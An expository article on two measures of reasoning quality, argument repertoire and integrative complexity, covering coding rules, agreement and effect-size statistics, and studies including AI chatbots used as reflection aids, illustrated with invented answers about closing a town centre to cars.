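# Measuring reasoning quality through argument repertoire and integrative complexity

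## What these measures are and why people want them

Argument repertoire and integrative complexity are two ways of scoring how well someone has reasoned about an issue, based on what they say or write. Researchers measure argument repertoire by counting the relevant, distinct reasons a person can give for their own position and for the opposing one. To score integrative complexity, they rate a text from 1 to 7 on how far its author recognises distinct perspectives or dimensions and connects them. Psychologists and political communication researchers have applied such scores to survey answers, speeches and online discussions, and people who build AI chatbots for reflection now use related measures.

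Researchers want these scores because they can't mark a preference right or wrong, as they could an answer about the capital of Australia. If a survey asks whether a town should close its centre to cars, two sensible, well-informed residents can disagree without either making an error. A researcher who wants to know whether a discussion improved a resident's answer therefore has to look at something besides the answer, usually the resident's reasoning for it.

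### Scoring what people say

Content coding means scoring what people write or say by following written rules. Researchers choose the unit to score (a message, a paragraph, a whole answer), define the categories or scale points, train coders, and have at least two of them score the same texts separately to see how closely they agree. The rules can be very simple. Price, Nir and Cappella (2006), in *Normative and Informational Influences in Online Political Discussions*, recorded 60 online group discussions of George W. Bush's and Al Gore's tax plans, and sorted what participants wrote into bare expressions of preference and reasons for a point of view. "Gore's plan is better" would be a bare preference, and adding "because it helps families like mine" would supply a reason.

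Suppose a resident is answering the question about cars in the town centre. Here are three answers she might give, all invented.

Answer A: "I'm against it. The shops will lose trade, and my mother can't walk far."

She gives answer B after using a reflection aid, in this case an AI chatbot meant to help people think through their own view. She repeats answer A and adds, "Supporters say the air would be cleaner and the streets safer."

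Answer C: "I'm against a full closure. It would give us cleaner air and safer streets, but it would hurt trade and limit access for people like my mother. Permits for those who can't walk would keep most of the benefits and reduce the harm."

B and C contain the same four considerations: trade, her mother's access, air and safety. B only lists them, but in C she weighs the gains against the costs and suggests a way to keep most of the gains. A coder who only counts the considerations will score B and C the same, while a coder who scores connections will rate C higher.

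This is a difference in the structure of her thought, which is how many considerations she takes in and how she relates them. The content is what she believes about shops and air. Integrative complexity concerns only structure, according to *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, a University of British Columbia (UBC) page on the psychologist Peter Suedfeld's work there. So a neighbour who wants the closure, but argues for it with the same trade-off and the same permits, should get the same score as answer C.

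Much of the appeal is that a coder can hold opponents to the same standard, whatever they argue, without deciding who is right about cars. This is also a serious limit, because coders who count reasons have to judge whether a reason is relevant but not whether it is true. *Argument repertoire*, in the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, reports that the measure's developers did not try to separate accurate reasons from inaccurate ones. "The shops will lose trade" would still count as a reason even if closures in similar towns had raised shop takings.

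How the text was produced also matters. Some researchers elicit reasons with a question. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) asked respondents to write down the reasons for their own opinions and the reasons others might have for the opposite ones. Other researchers use reasons that people offer unprompted, as in the Bush and Gore discussions. Suedfeld's laboratory did both. It had students write a paragraph on each of several campus problems under time limits, and it scored the speeches and writings of political leaders such as Václav Havel.

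Answers to a direct question about the other side show what a person can produce on request, which may be well beyond what she considers when nobody asks. So if an aid asks for opposing reasons and the later answer contains some, part of the gain may just be a response to the request. Unprompted text is closer to her habits, but a missing reason is hard to interpret. The resident who writes answer A may never have thought about air quality, or she may have left it out because she saw no point in helping her opponents.

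### What would make a preference better

Preference quality is how far a preference is informed, coherent, the person's own and likely to serve them. No single test settles it. Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, found no consensus on what makes an opinion a good one after nearly a century of debate, and saw trouble with each of the five criteria that researchers use most:

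- Information: nobody has an agreed account of which facts a voter needs.
- Consistency across issues: people with strong, consistent views are also especially prone to dismiss good counter-arguments.
- Fit with values: values conflict, and political talk affects which ones people apply.
- Reliance on strong arguments: researchers usually identify a "strong" argument by asking people which ones they find compelling, and appeals to fear do well on that test.
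- Following a party: party leaders can end up responding to opinions that they themselves created.

According to Druckman, the ideal test would be whether people would make the same choice after seeing its consequences and those of the alternative. This test is impossible because nobody can experience both outcomes. He proposes that researchers study how people form opinions, above all whether they are trying to be accurate, instead of grading the substance of those opinions. Psychologists commonly induce the motive to be accurate by asking people to justify their opinions, and Druckman suggests that expecting to have to do so may be enough.

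This is probably the best argument for measuring reasoning at all. But Druckman's standard concerns a motive, which coders can't see in the text they are given.

The requirement that a preference be the person's own is even harder to pin down when an AI system helps form it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences when asked for them. In one classic result, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. On this view, answering a reflection aid's questions helps form the resident's preferences, so the aid cannot simply uncover what she wanted all along. Kanwal and Tran accept that such influence is unavoidable, and ask that the resulting changes be coherent, reflectively endorsed, well grounded in evidence and free of manipulation.

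Other papers make related distinctions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, one the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, tends to weaken people's ownership of their views, while philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition preserves it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is more hopeful about prompting in general, and cites consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs gave more stable statements of their preferences.

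### From richer reasoning to a better preference

The inference being tested is that an aid that enriches people's stated reasoning also improves their preferences. There is decent evidence that an aid can enrich stated reasoning. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 three-person groups. Before discussing a policy, some participants spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their view, some reflected alone in writing, and some watched an irrelevant video. A language model then scored the discussions for justification, respect and constructiveness, and the groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than both of the others. The paper's conclusion is about the quality of discussion. Concluding that preferences also improved would take several more steps, any of which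 could fail.

One possibility is that answer B does not reflect the resident's thinking. The chatbot may have listed cleaner air and safer streets, and the resident may have copied both without giving either any weight. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes a similar case, in which participants wrote essays on whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. Eight of them had argued only against the offer. After late access to a chatbot, they added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's responses. They may have arrived at those arguments independently, and we cannot tell from the essays alone. Such copying is one route to surface compliance, which means producing the features a measure counts without the reasoning behind them.

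Text can mislead in other ways. Price and colleagues point out that members of a group may hide their private views or adapt them to the majority. A resident who has weighed the closure for weeks may still write answer A because she is in a hurry.

Asking people how well they reflected does not solve this problem. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), one participant justified high ratings for their own reflection by citing two factors, money and their husband's feelings. Participants generally rated their reflection highly, yet 80% wanted support from a conversational agent, mainly to find thoughts they had overlooked or to reflect more deeply. Self-reports can also stay the same when measures coded from text change. In the first of two experiments in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot that introduced missing arguments raised the number of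 distinct arguments participants made by roughly 10%, from a control average of 14.7. Perceived openness to a wide range of viewpoints did not change significantly in either experiment.

Even if the text is honest, the thinking behind it may not affect the preference. *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2023) contrasts two families of theory. In the first, reasons cause opinions. A person asked for an opinion samples some of the considerations in her head and averages them. If single considerations vary with variance σ², an opinion that averages J of them has variance σ²/J, so someone who thinks of four considerations instead of one should give answers with a quarter of the variance. More reflection should therefore make opinions steadier. In the second, reasons are rationalisations. The resident dislikes the closure at once and afterwards finds arguments to defend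 her reaction. More reflection would change little, or would harden her position as she accumulates one-sided arguments.

Blumenau's own survey experiment in the UK at least partly supports the second view. Asking people for their reasons first had almost no effect on how stable, consistent or polarised their opinions were. But his prompt asked only for reasons supporting the respondent's own view, so the result is weaker evidence about an aid that presses people to consider the other side.

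Finally, people may really think about an issue and change their preference without improving it. Druckman describes a month-long experiment on universal health care that randomly assigned people to read one strong argument for or against it. Some then saw the same message again in the second and third weeks, while others chose their own reading, which tended to agree with what they had read first. Both groups rejected the opposite argument when they read it in week four. Arguments had plainly shaped their opinions, but they would have ended up on the other side if they had read the other message first. The same could happen to the resident. If the chatbot suggested permits and the town cannot run a permit scheme, answer C is still better constructed, but the flat opposition in answer A would have served her mother better.

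### Three statistics

Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the share of texts on which they agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that Pe comes from multiplying the two coders' rates of using each category and adding up the products.

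Suppose two coders read 100 answers and mark whether each contains a reason for the other side. Each marks 30 as "yes", and they agree on 80 of the 100. Then Pe = 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. If such reasons are rarer and each coder marks only 10 as "yes", they can still agree on 80 answers, but only if they never both mark the same answer "yes". Kappa then falls to about −0.11.

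Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one that treats each observer as tossing a fair coin. Under that definition, both of the examples above would have a kappa of 0.60. A high kappa shows only that coders apply the rules alike, and they could agree perfectly on a rule that has nothing to do with good reasoning.

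The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, so an r of 0.30 means they share 9%. Researchers use r to compare one measure with another, and sometimes to compare coders' scores on a numerical scale. It can overstate agreement between coders, because a coder who always scores one point higher than a colleague correlates perfectly with her even though their scores never match.

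Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups. Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large effects, though *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that he called these cut-offs arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives somewhat lower values of d for social psychology (0.15, 0.36 and 0.65), and values of 0.12, 0.24 and 0.41 for the correlation r. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot groups scored higher than the groups that watched the video, with a d of 0.31, a little under the field's typical effect of 0.36.

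One can also turn d into a probability, which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes as easier to understand. If scores in both conditions follow bell curves of equal width, d = 0.31 means that a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Because d depends on the spread of scores, the same gain can look larger in one study than in another. An extra half a reason per answer gives d = 0.5 if the standard deviation is one reason, but d = 0.25 if it is two.

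## Counting reasons on each side

Argument repertoire is a shortened version of a longer interview. Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist who studied how people argue, placed people at the highest level if they could give several explanations backed by genuine evidence, raise counterarguments to their own explanation, and still conclude in its favour. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki, she needed face-to-face interviews and repeated probes to draw out the little evidence people had. Cappella and colleagues wanted a measure that would fit in a survey, so they kept the reasons and counterarguments but left out the evidence and how coherent the reasons were.

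### From an answer to two counts

The researcher first asks for the respondent's position, because a coder needs it to tell own-side reasons from other-side ones. In the survey that Cappella and colleagues used, people rated each of the two main American parties on a four-point scale of favourability. They then answered two open questions about each party, on why they felt that way and why other people might feel the opposite. For the town centre, a researcher would ask whether the resident favours closing it to cars, what her reasons are, and what reasons someone on the other side might have.

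The coder then gives one point for each relevant reason, meaning one that people recognise in public debate as plausible. Saying that you like Republicans, or know some, scores no points. The resident would get a point for "the shops will lose trade" but not for "I've never trusted the mayor". A good reason could therefore score zero if nobody has yet given it in public.

Repeating a reason does not raise the count. The coders in *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), an experiment on how the design of a discussion page affects what people write, counted only non-redundant arguments for and against immigration. By this rule, "The shops will lose trade and their takings will fall" would count as one reason, because both clauses make the same point. A single sentence can also contain several reasons. In the tax discussions that Price and colleagues coded, a participant wrote that Gore would keep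 any surplus and create more government programmes, while Bush would return some of it to taxpayers. The coders counted one argument against Gore and one for Bush.

Reasons that partly overlap are difficult to count. If the resident mentions cleaner air and fewer asthma attacks, she may be giving two reasons, or one reason and an elaboration of it. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve experiments on everyday reasoning about social and political issues. In one, high school students and trained judges separately sorted the students' points into main and supporting points, and they agreed 62% of the time. They agreed 78% of the time on whether a main point was relevant. Perkins considers this level of agreement reasonable for such a subjective task. But if about half the points were main points, students and judges would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so 62% suggests that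 the boundary between main and supporting points is blurry.

These rules are enough to score the resident's three answers. In answer A she gives two reasons for opposing the closure, trade and her mother's access, and none for supporting it, so it scores 2+0. Answer B adds cleaner air and safer streets, for 2+2. These count even though she attributes them to supporters, because the second open question asks for the other side's reasons. Answer C also scores 2+2. Her suggestion of permits isn't counted because it is a way of reconciling the four reasons, not a fifth reason.

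Coders usually agree fairly well on such counts. Cappella and colleagues report that their measure is reliable, and in *Nudge for Deliberativeness* Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for reasons against immigration and 0.84 for reasons in favour. Perkins correlated two judges' scores and found 0.70 for own-side arguments and 0.93 for other-side arguments across his first seven experiments. He also put their scores on a common scale before pooling them, which removes any constant gap. But when 39 adults wrote about a nuclear freeze, the correlation for other-side arguments was only 0.53, so each project has to check its own coders, even for simple counts.

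Counts are less consistent from one issue to the next. Some of Perkins's students wrote about two issues on the same occasion, and the correlations between their scores on the two were nearly all between 0.35 and 0.61. The resident's answer about cars therefore helps only a little in predicting how she would reason about school funding.

### What the total hides

Let O be the number of own-side reasons and X the number of other-side reasons. Argument repertoire is usually the total, O + X. A researcher could also use X alone, the difference O − X, or the own-side share, O / (O + X). Perkins uses this share as his measure of myside bias. The table gives all four measures for the resident's answers and for two more invented sets of answers.

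| Answer | O | X | Total | Difference | Own-side share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four reasons against, none for | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| One reason on each side | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A resident who lists four objections to the closure gets the same total as one who gives two reasons on each side. The total alone is therefore not enough to evaluate a reflection aid. If the average total rises from two to four, the aid may have shown people reasons for the other side or only given them more reasons for their own.

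The difference and the share have the opposite problem, because they measure balance and ignore quantity. One reason on each side scores the same as five on each side. Both measures also improve when someone gives fewer reasons for her own view. The other-side count avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure whether someone can defend her own position. For most purposes it is sensible to report O and X separately, since anyone can calculate the other figures from them.

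Another problem with treating balance as the goal is that one side of an issue may have better support. A well-informed person should then have more reasons for that side, and probably holds her view because of them. On whether vaccines cause autism, for example, a share of 0.50 would be a bad sign. Perkins partly deals with this by choosing "genuinely vexed" issues, on which people could find plenty to say for either side from common knowledge. On such issues, a short list for the opposing side indicates a gap in the person's reasoning.

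Balance may also just be a sign of indecision. Perkins recruited the 39 adults through posters asking for people facing a major personal decision, such as one about a job or marriage. They gave an average of 4.7 reasons for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. On the nuclear freeze, the same people gave an average of 2.5 reasons for their own side and 1.4 against it. The average own-side share was 0.56 for the personal decision and 0.71 for the freeze. They had spent far longer on the personal decision (125 hours, by their own estimate, compared with 10.5), but as Perkins points out, he had selected people who were having trouble making up their minds.

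### Evidence from the Electronic Dialogue project

The evidence that argument repertoire measures opinion quality comes mainly from Electronic Dialogue, a year-long study of the 2000 presidential campaign. Price describes its design in *Citizens Deliberating Online* (2009). The researchers drew a random sample from a commercial survey panel whose members had received free internet equipment for their televisions. Just over half of those approached agreed to take part, and 84% of these completed the two baseline surveys in February and March, leaving 1,684 people. The sample was broadly representative of the country, but it had slightly too many men and too few non-white people, people without a high school education, and people with little interest in politics.

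The researchers randomly chose 915 of the 1,684 participants and invited them to roughly monthly online discussions. They asked another 139 to complete the same surveys without any discussions, and surveyed the remaining 630 only at the beginning and end. The invitees formed 60 groups: 20 liberal, 20 conservative and 20 mixed.

Cappella and colleagues support their measure by appealing to construct validity, meaning that it relates to other things as expected in theory. People with higher repertoire scores were older, more educated, more knowledgeable about politics and more strongly committed to a party. They followed the news more closely and talked about politics more often. They were also more likely to attend the discussions and to contribute when they did. According to Price, argument repertoire predicted attendance better than any other measure in the baseline surveys, but the best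 models, some with as many as thirty predictors, explained less than 20% of the variation in attendance.

This is good evidence that the count reflects political engagement, but weaker evidence that it reflects quality, because a keen partisan who loves arguing would have much the same profile. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki itself raises this possibility. Party commitment is an especially awkward item on the list, since one might expect committed partisans to reason one-sidedly, and a total of own-side and other-side reasons can't show whether they did.

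The project also tested whether discussion increases people's repertoires. Cappella and colleagues found that those who attended scored higher afterwards, specifically on the issues their groups had discussed. This makes learning from the discussion a more plausible explanation than general enthusiasm. But attendance was voluntary, and typically only 30% to 40% of invitees came. The gain remained when the researchers accounted for this self-selection by adjusting for people's earlier repertoire scores and for a propensity score, an estimate of how likely each person was to attend given dozens of baseline characteristics.

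Such adjustments work only for differences the surveys measured. Someone whose interest in the campaign grew over the summer might have attended more discussions and picked up more arguments from television. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would avoid this problem, because invitations were random. But it would dilute any effect, since most of the people invited to a given discussion did not attend.

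### Disagreement and other-side reasons

People may learn the other side's reasons by talking to people who disagree with them. Price, Cappella and Nir (2002), in *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?*, tested this with the baseline surveys of the same 1,684 Americans, relating repertoire scores to how often people talked about politics, how much disagreement they met in those conversations, and other characteristics. People who reported more disagreement could give more reasons, particularly reasons why others might disagree with them.

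Price and colleagues conclude that exposure to disagreement contributes to this ability. The data are consistent with that, but the survey was cross-sectional. It measured everything at about the same time, so it cannot show which came first. People who already understand the case for the other party may be more willing to talk to its supporters. They may also be better at noticing when a colleague disagrees with them, which matters because the survey relied on people's own reports of disagreement. Or an interest in politics might lead people both to discuss it with opponents and to learn each side's reasons. Controlling for interest helps address this last possibility, but only as far as a few survey questions can measure interest.

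An experiment that controls who talks to whom would be a better test, and the liberal, conservative and mixed discussion groups come close to one. But the groups may have differed less than their labels suggest. Price reports that almost all of them, including the all-liberal and all-conservative ones, produced a reasonable balance of arguments for and against on most issues. People apparently raise opposing arguments even among allies, at least in a moderated discussion where they are asked a neutral question.

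### Myside bias

People do much worse when left to list reasons on their own. Myside bias is the tendency to produce or favour reasons for one's own position over those against it, and Perkins measured it in experiments with counts very like those used for argument repertoire. He gave people a question, asked for a snap judgement, and then told them to write down every point they thought of, even those that might not count in the end. The high school, college, graduate and law students he tested typically began with two to four arguments for their own side and about one for the other.

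Schooling makes little difference to how many arguments people give. In an earlier study that Perkins summarises, he and his colleagues compared first-year and fourth-year students in high school, college and graduate school. Students gained an average of a tenth of an argument per year of education. People who had been out of education for several years did no better than current students with similar schooling.

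Perkins then tested students before and after courses that ought to improve their reasoning. The table shows the average number of arguments before each course and the gain by the end. The last row combines three high school classes that took a course designed by his team. The course had sixteen one-hour lessons over four weeks and included exercises in finding reasons against one's own position.

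| Course | Students | Own side: before | Gain | Other side: before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school debate | 33 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Critical liberal arts (college) | 35 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Educational design (graduate) | 27 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Law, first year | 41 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Perkins's reasoning course | 37 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Most strikingly, after two semesters debate students had one more argument for their own position and no more for the opposing one. Debaters may have to argue either side of a motion, sometimes both in one weekend, and their teachers had stressed attention to both. Only Perkins's course produced a statistically significant gain in other-side arguments. The judges didn't know which answers came from before a course and which from after, but there was no untaught comparison class, and the course had trained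 students to produce what the judges counted. The result shows that people can learn to produce other-side reasons, but not whether they would still do so months later, when nobody was testing them.

Among 99 college, graduate and law students, those who scored higher on a short IQ test tended to give more arguments for their own side (r = 0.37) but not for the other side (r = −0.08). Perkins concludes that intelligent people use their intelligence to support their own case. A group of 36 high school students did not show this pattern, and he has no explanation for the exception.

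Given these correlations, the choice of formula affects how strongly the score is related to ability. Suppose for simplicity that O and X vary equally across people and are uncorrelated. The total would then correlate with ability at (0.37 − 0.08)/√2, or about 0.21, and the difference at (0.37 + 0.08)/√2, or about 0.32. Abler students would therefore tend to score higher on argument repertoire and to be more one-sided, while the other-side count would be almost unrelated to ability.

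Psychologists have since found similar results in other tasks, though abler students were usually as biased as their classmates, not more so. This holds both when students write arguments for and against a policy and when they grade other people's arguments. Ability helps more when researchers explicitly tell people to set their beliefs aside, as in logic problems with premises everyone knows are false. A plausible explanation is that abler students are better at suppressing an opinion once they know they should, but no better at realising this without being told. Most of this work used university students, who cover a limited range of ability, so the link between ability and bias could be stronger in the general population.

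### Asking for the other side

Asking people to look for reasons on the other side helps a great deal, as we would expect if they neglect that side because they don't think to look. In one experiment, Perkins had 20 high school students write about one issue as usual, then simply asked them for as many reasons as possible on both sides of another. The average number of other-side arguments rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Own-side arguments fell from 3.1 to 2.5, although this drop was not statistically significant and some students may have been short of time.

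This result looks quite different depending on the formula. The total rose only 15%, from 3.9 to 4.5. The difference between the sides shrank from 2.3 to 0.5, which looks as if bias nearly disappeared, but a third of that change came from students giving fewer reasons for their own view.

Perkins made this request to see whether it would work as well as the long individual interviews his team had already held with another 20 students. After those students listed their initial arguments, an interviewer pressed them to expand on both sides and set quotas for further arguments, but never supplied an argument or a fact about the issue. The students initially gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. They then added 3.8 for their own side and 4.9 for the other. Other-side arguments rose from about 16% of the total to 45%, which was not significantly different from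 an even split.

A plain request more than doubled the number of opposing reasons people gave, so they know many more than they volunteer. A chatbot that makes the same request could get a similar gain without teaching the resident anything. Even cues in the design of a web page can raise the count. A gain means more if the resident later gives opposing reasons on her own, in answer to a question that doesn't ask for them.

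### Truth, strength, weight and fluency

Critics can reasonably object that counting reasons leaves out most of what makes reasoning good. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a review of research on how children and teenagers learn to argue, lists several skills of a proficient arguer, including justifying claims effectively, defending them against challenges and criticising the opponent's reasoning. Someone can list four reasons without doing any of these things, and researchers need a separate code to record whether she answers an opposing view.

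Cappella and colleagues argue that a coder often can't judge from a short answer whether a reason is true. In their example, someone favours the Republicans because the party's policies favour the poor over the rich. This looks like a mistake, but the person may believe that policies which enrich the wealthy eventually benefit the poor. They therefore leave accuracy to factual questions elsewhere in the survey. This is reasonable as long as researchers ask those questions and report both results, because the two can differ. In Electronic Dialogue, Price found significant gains in argument repertoire after discussion but modest gains at best in knowledge of the issues.

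The evidence on argument strength favours counting more than one might expect. Perkins's judges counted the arguments on each side of an answer and also rated that side's overall quality. The ratings correlated with the counts at 0.67 for the student's own side and 0.89 for the other side. The second figure is probably so high partly because many answers had nothing on the other side and so scored low on both measures. Perkins argues that counts work because most people's arguments are sparse and uncomplicated, and he accepts that counts would be too simple for a professional philosophy paper. By the same reasoning, they may be too simple for an answer written with a chatbot's help, since his evidence comes from students with pen and paper, who rarely had the material to pad a list.

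The objection about weight, that a person can state a reason without letting it influence her, is harder to answer. When students in Perkins's long interviews picked their two strongest arguments for the other side, an average of 1.55 of the two had come up only after prompting, so by their own judgment the new arguments were not just filler. Yet only three of the 20 students changed their position. Of the rest, five changed how confident they were, and four of those five became more confident. The counts would be the same whether the students had weighed the new arguments and rightly found them unconvincing or had ignored them.

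*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) studied AI agents playing citizens with assigned views. Over three rounds of debate, the agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons, and most gave reasons for both sides. But the paper warns that its measures do not show whether the agents updated their views in response to one another. Language models can easily produce arguments for any position, so the result is little evidence of how people reason. It does show that long, two-sided lists of reasons can be produced without weighing the reasons.

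In the tax discussions of 2000, however, people's arguments do seem to have had some connection with their opinions. The arguments they made themselves predicted which plan they favoured afterwards, even after Price and colleagues had taken their earlier preference into account. But this analysis measured whether a person's arguments favoured Bush or Gore, not how many she could give on each side. It also can't rule out that people had already shifted and were arguing for their new view.

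Finally, the count may favour people who know a lot and write easily, though wordiness doesn't seem to be the main problem. Perkins had 30 students answer one question aloud and another in writing. The high school students among them produced significantly more sentences when speaking, but no more arguments. The number of arguments students first wrote down also didn't predict how many more they could produce when he set a quota. One would expect it to do so if the count mainly measured general fluency with ideas.

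Knowledge is harder to separate out, because Cappella and colleagues cite correlations with education and political knowledge as support for their measure. A valid measure should show those correlations if reasoning well about politics requires knowing something about it. But they are a source of error if the aim is to find out how carefully someone thought, given what she knew, because a well-read resident who quickly lists six familiar arguments will outscore a neighbour who thought hard about two. Comparing the same person before and after reflection removes most of this error, since her education and vocabulary stay the same, but it doesn't help if the aid gave her the reasons in the meantime.

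## Scoring integrative complexity

Answers B and C both score 2+2 on argument repertoire. Their integrative complexity scores should differ, because coders look at how the resident relates her reasons to one another.

### From a personality trait to a score for any text

The measure began as a personality test. In 1967, Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that people differ in conceptual complexity, a fairly stable tendency to see several dimensions in a situation and to connect them. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) traces this idea to a 1961 theory in which children pass through four stages of increasing complexity and can stop before the last. Schroder and colleagues replaced the stages with a continuum.

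To score a person's integrative complexity on a seven-point scale, researchers gave her the beginning of a sentence, such as "Rules…" or "When I am criticized…", and a minute or two to turn it into a short paragraph. This worked only moderately well, because in most studies most scores fell between 1 and 2, which made it hard to tell people apart. Suedfeld and colleagues later recommended allowing up to ten minutes per paragraph.

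In 1976 Suedfeld and a colleague applied the same scale to historical documents, which were not written for psychological research. It turned out to work on almost any connected text, and researchers have since scored speeches, letters, diaries and interviews. The theory also changed. Suedfeld's review of this research, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), treats integrative complexity as a state, the structure of someone's thinking in a particular situation at a particular time. Conceptual complexity is the corresponding trait.

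There is some evidence that people carry a level of complexity from one subject to another, but that a good deal also depends on the subject. When people took the sentence test twice, their scores correlated in the 0.80s or 0.90s if the sentences came from the same area of life, but only between the 0.40s and the 0.70s if the areas varied. Perkins found a similar pattern for counts of reasons.

*Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model, in which people adjust how complexly they think according to how important and urgent a problem is, what other problems they have to solve at the same time, and what resources they have. On this account, a resident who writes a subtle answer about the town centre and a blunt one about school funding may have decided that only the first was worth the effort. The stable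 trait might then be skill at recognising which situations call for complex thought. Simulation studies with business executives support this possibility, although as of 2003 nobody had tested it on historical texts.

On the state account, a short conversation with a chatbot could plausibly raise someone's score, but so could more mundane factors. People score higher when they have had time to think or plan, and higher in writing than in speech. If one group spends ten minutes with a reflection aid and another answers straight away, the first group may write more complex answers because they had more time to think. A fair comparison group needs the same time to think and should answer in the same medium.

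### Choosing a passage

A coder first decides what to score. The unit is a stretch of text about one idea, usually a paragraph, but the coder can split a long paragraph or merge several short ones. She leaves out quotations, proverbs and ironic remarks, as well as pure description, which contains no judgement whose structure she could score. For example, "The centre has 400 parking spaces and a market on Tuesdays" would get no score, rather than a score of 1.

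For archival work, researchers collect all the scorable paragraphs by a person from a given period and randomly choose at least five. They remove, as far as they can, anything that might identify the source and give the paragraphs to coders who don't know it. The analysis uses the average of the paragraphs' scores.

Averaging matters because a person's score can vary widely from one paragraph to the next. If one person's paragraph scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of five randomly chosen paragraphs has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 1 for a single paragraph. A survey respondent who writes one short answer gives the coder only one paragraph to score, so her score is unreliable, and a trial has to compare large groups.

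Different patterns of scores can also produce the same average. A person who always scores 3, recognising two perspectives but never connecting them, has the same mean as someone who scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is hard to justify from the definitions.

### The seven points

The standard rules are in *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual*, which Baker-Brown and colleagues published in 1992. The manual defines the four odd-numbered points on the scale, and scorers give even-numbered scores to passages that fall between those points.

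| Score | What the passage shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | One dimension or perspective, applied consistently, with no differentiation |
| 3 | At least two distinct dimensions or perspectives, with no connection between them |
| 5 | Explicit connections between them, such as a trade-off, an interaction or a shared category |
| 7 | A general principle that explains how the parts relate, and when particular connections hold |
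| 2, 4, 6 | The feature needed for the next odd score is implicit or only starting to emerge |

A person differentiates by seeing that an issue has several dimensions, such as cost, safety and fairness, or by accepting that there is more than one reasonable view of it. Integration depends on differentiation, because a person has to distinguish dimensions or views before connecting them.

*Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (Tetlock, 1984) gives an example of each odd score from interviews about British politics. The speaker who scores 1 argues that Britain has been living beyond its means and must tighten its belt, and that nobody in touch with economic reality could deny it. The speaker who scores 3 thinks that the economy needs limits on wage increases but that strict limits would be political suicide. This speaker judges the policy on two dimensions,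 economic and political, but does not connect them.

The example of a 5 concerns a bill to nationalise the steel industry, which the opposition attacked loudly in public while working constructively on its details in committee. The speaker reconciles the two: the party had to satisfy its local supporters, but it knew the bill would pass and had serious improvements to suggest. In the example of a 7, a speaker describes the tension between paying for welfare and stimulating private business, and also explains what determines the right balance between them. The speaker says that no simple rule resolves the tension because the balance depends on the state of the pound, trade and unemployment, which is why the government's priorities change from year to year and look inconsistent.

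The even scores take the most judgement. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines* explain the correct scores for 80 practice paragraphs, and most of the 2s are opinions with some qualification. For example, a paragraph on why some work is important and how to do it gets a 2 because the phrase "among other things" hints that other methods exist. A paragraph typically gets a 4 when the writer implies a connection without stating it.

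The guidelines also list things that look like complexity and don't count:

- Several reasons for a single opinion are only a list.
- Describing how things changed over time is a sequence, with no differentiation.
- Mentioning a view only to knock it down is a straw man.
- One thing affecting another is simple cause and effect, whereas two things affecting each other can count as integration.

Once a passage scores 3, adding more distinctions doesn't raise its score unless the writer connects some of them.

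Certain words can alert a coder to a likely score. "Absolutely" and "everyone agrees" suggest a 1, and "on the other hand" and "nevertheless" suggest a 3. But according to the manual, such words are neither necessary nor sufficient for a score, so a coder has to look at how the writer uses them.

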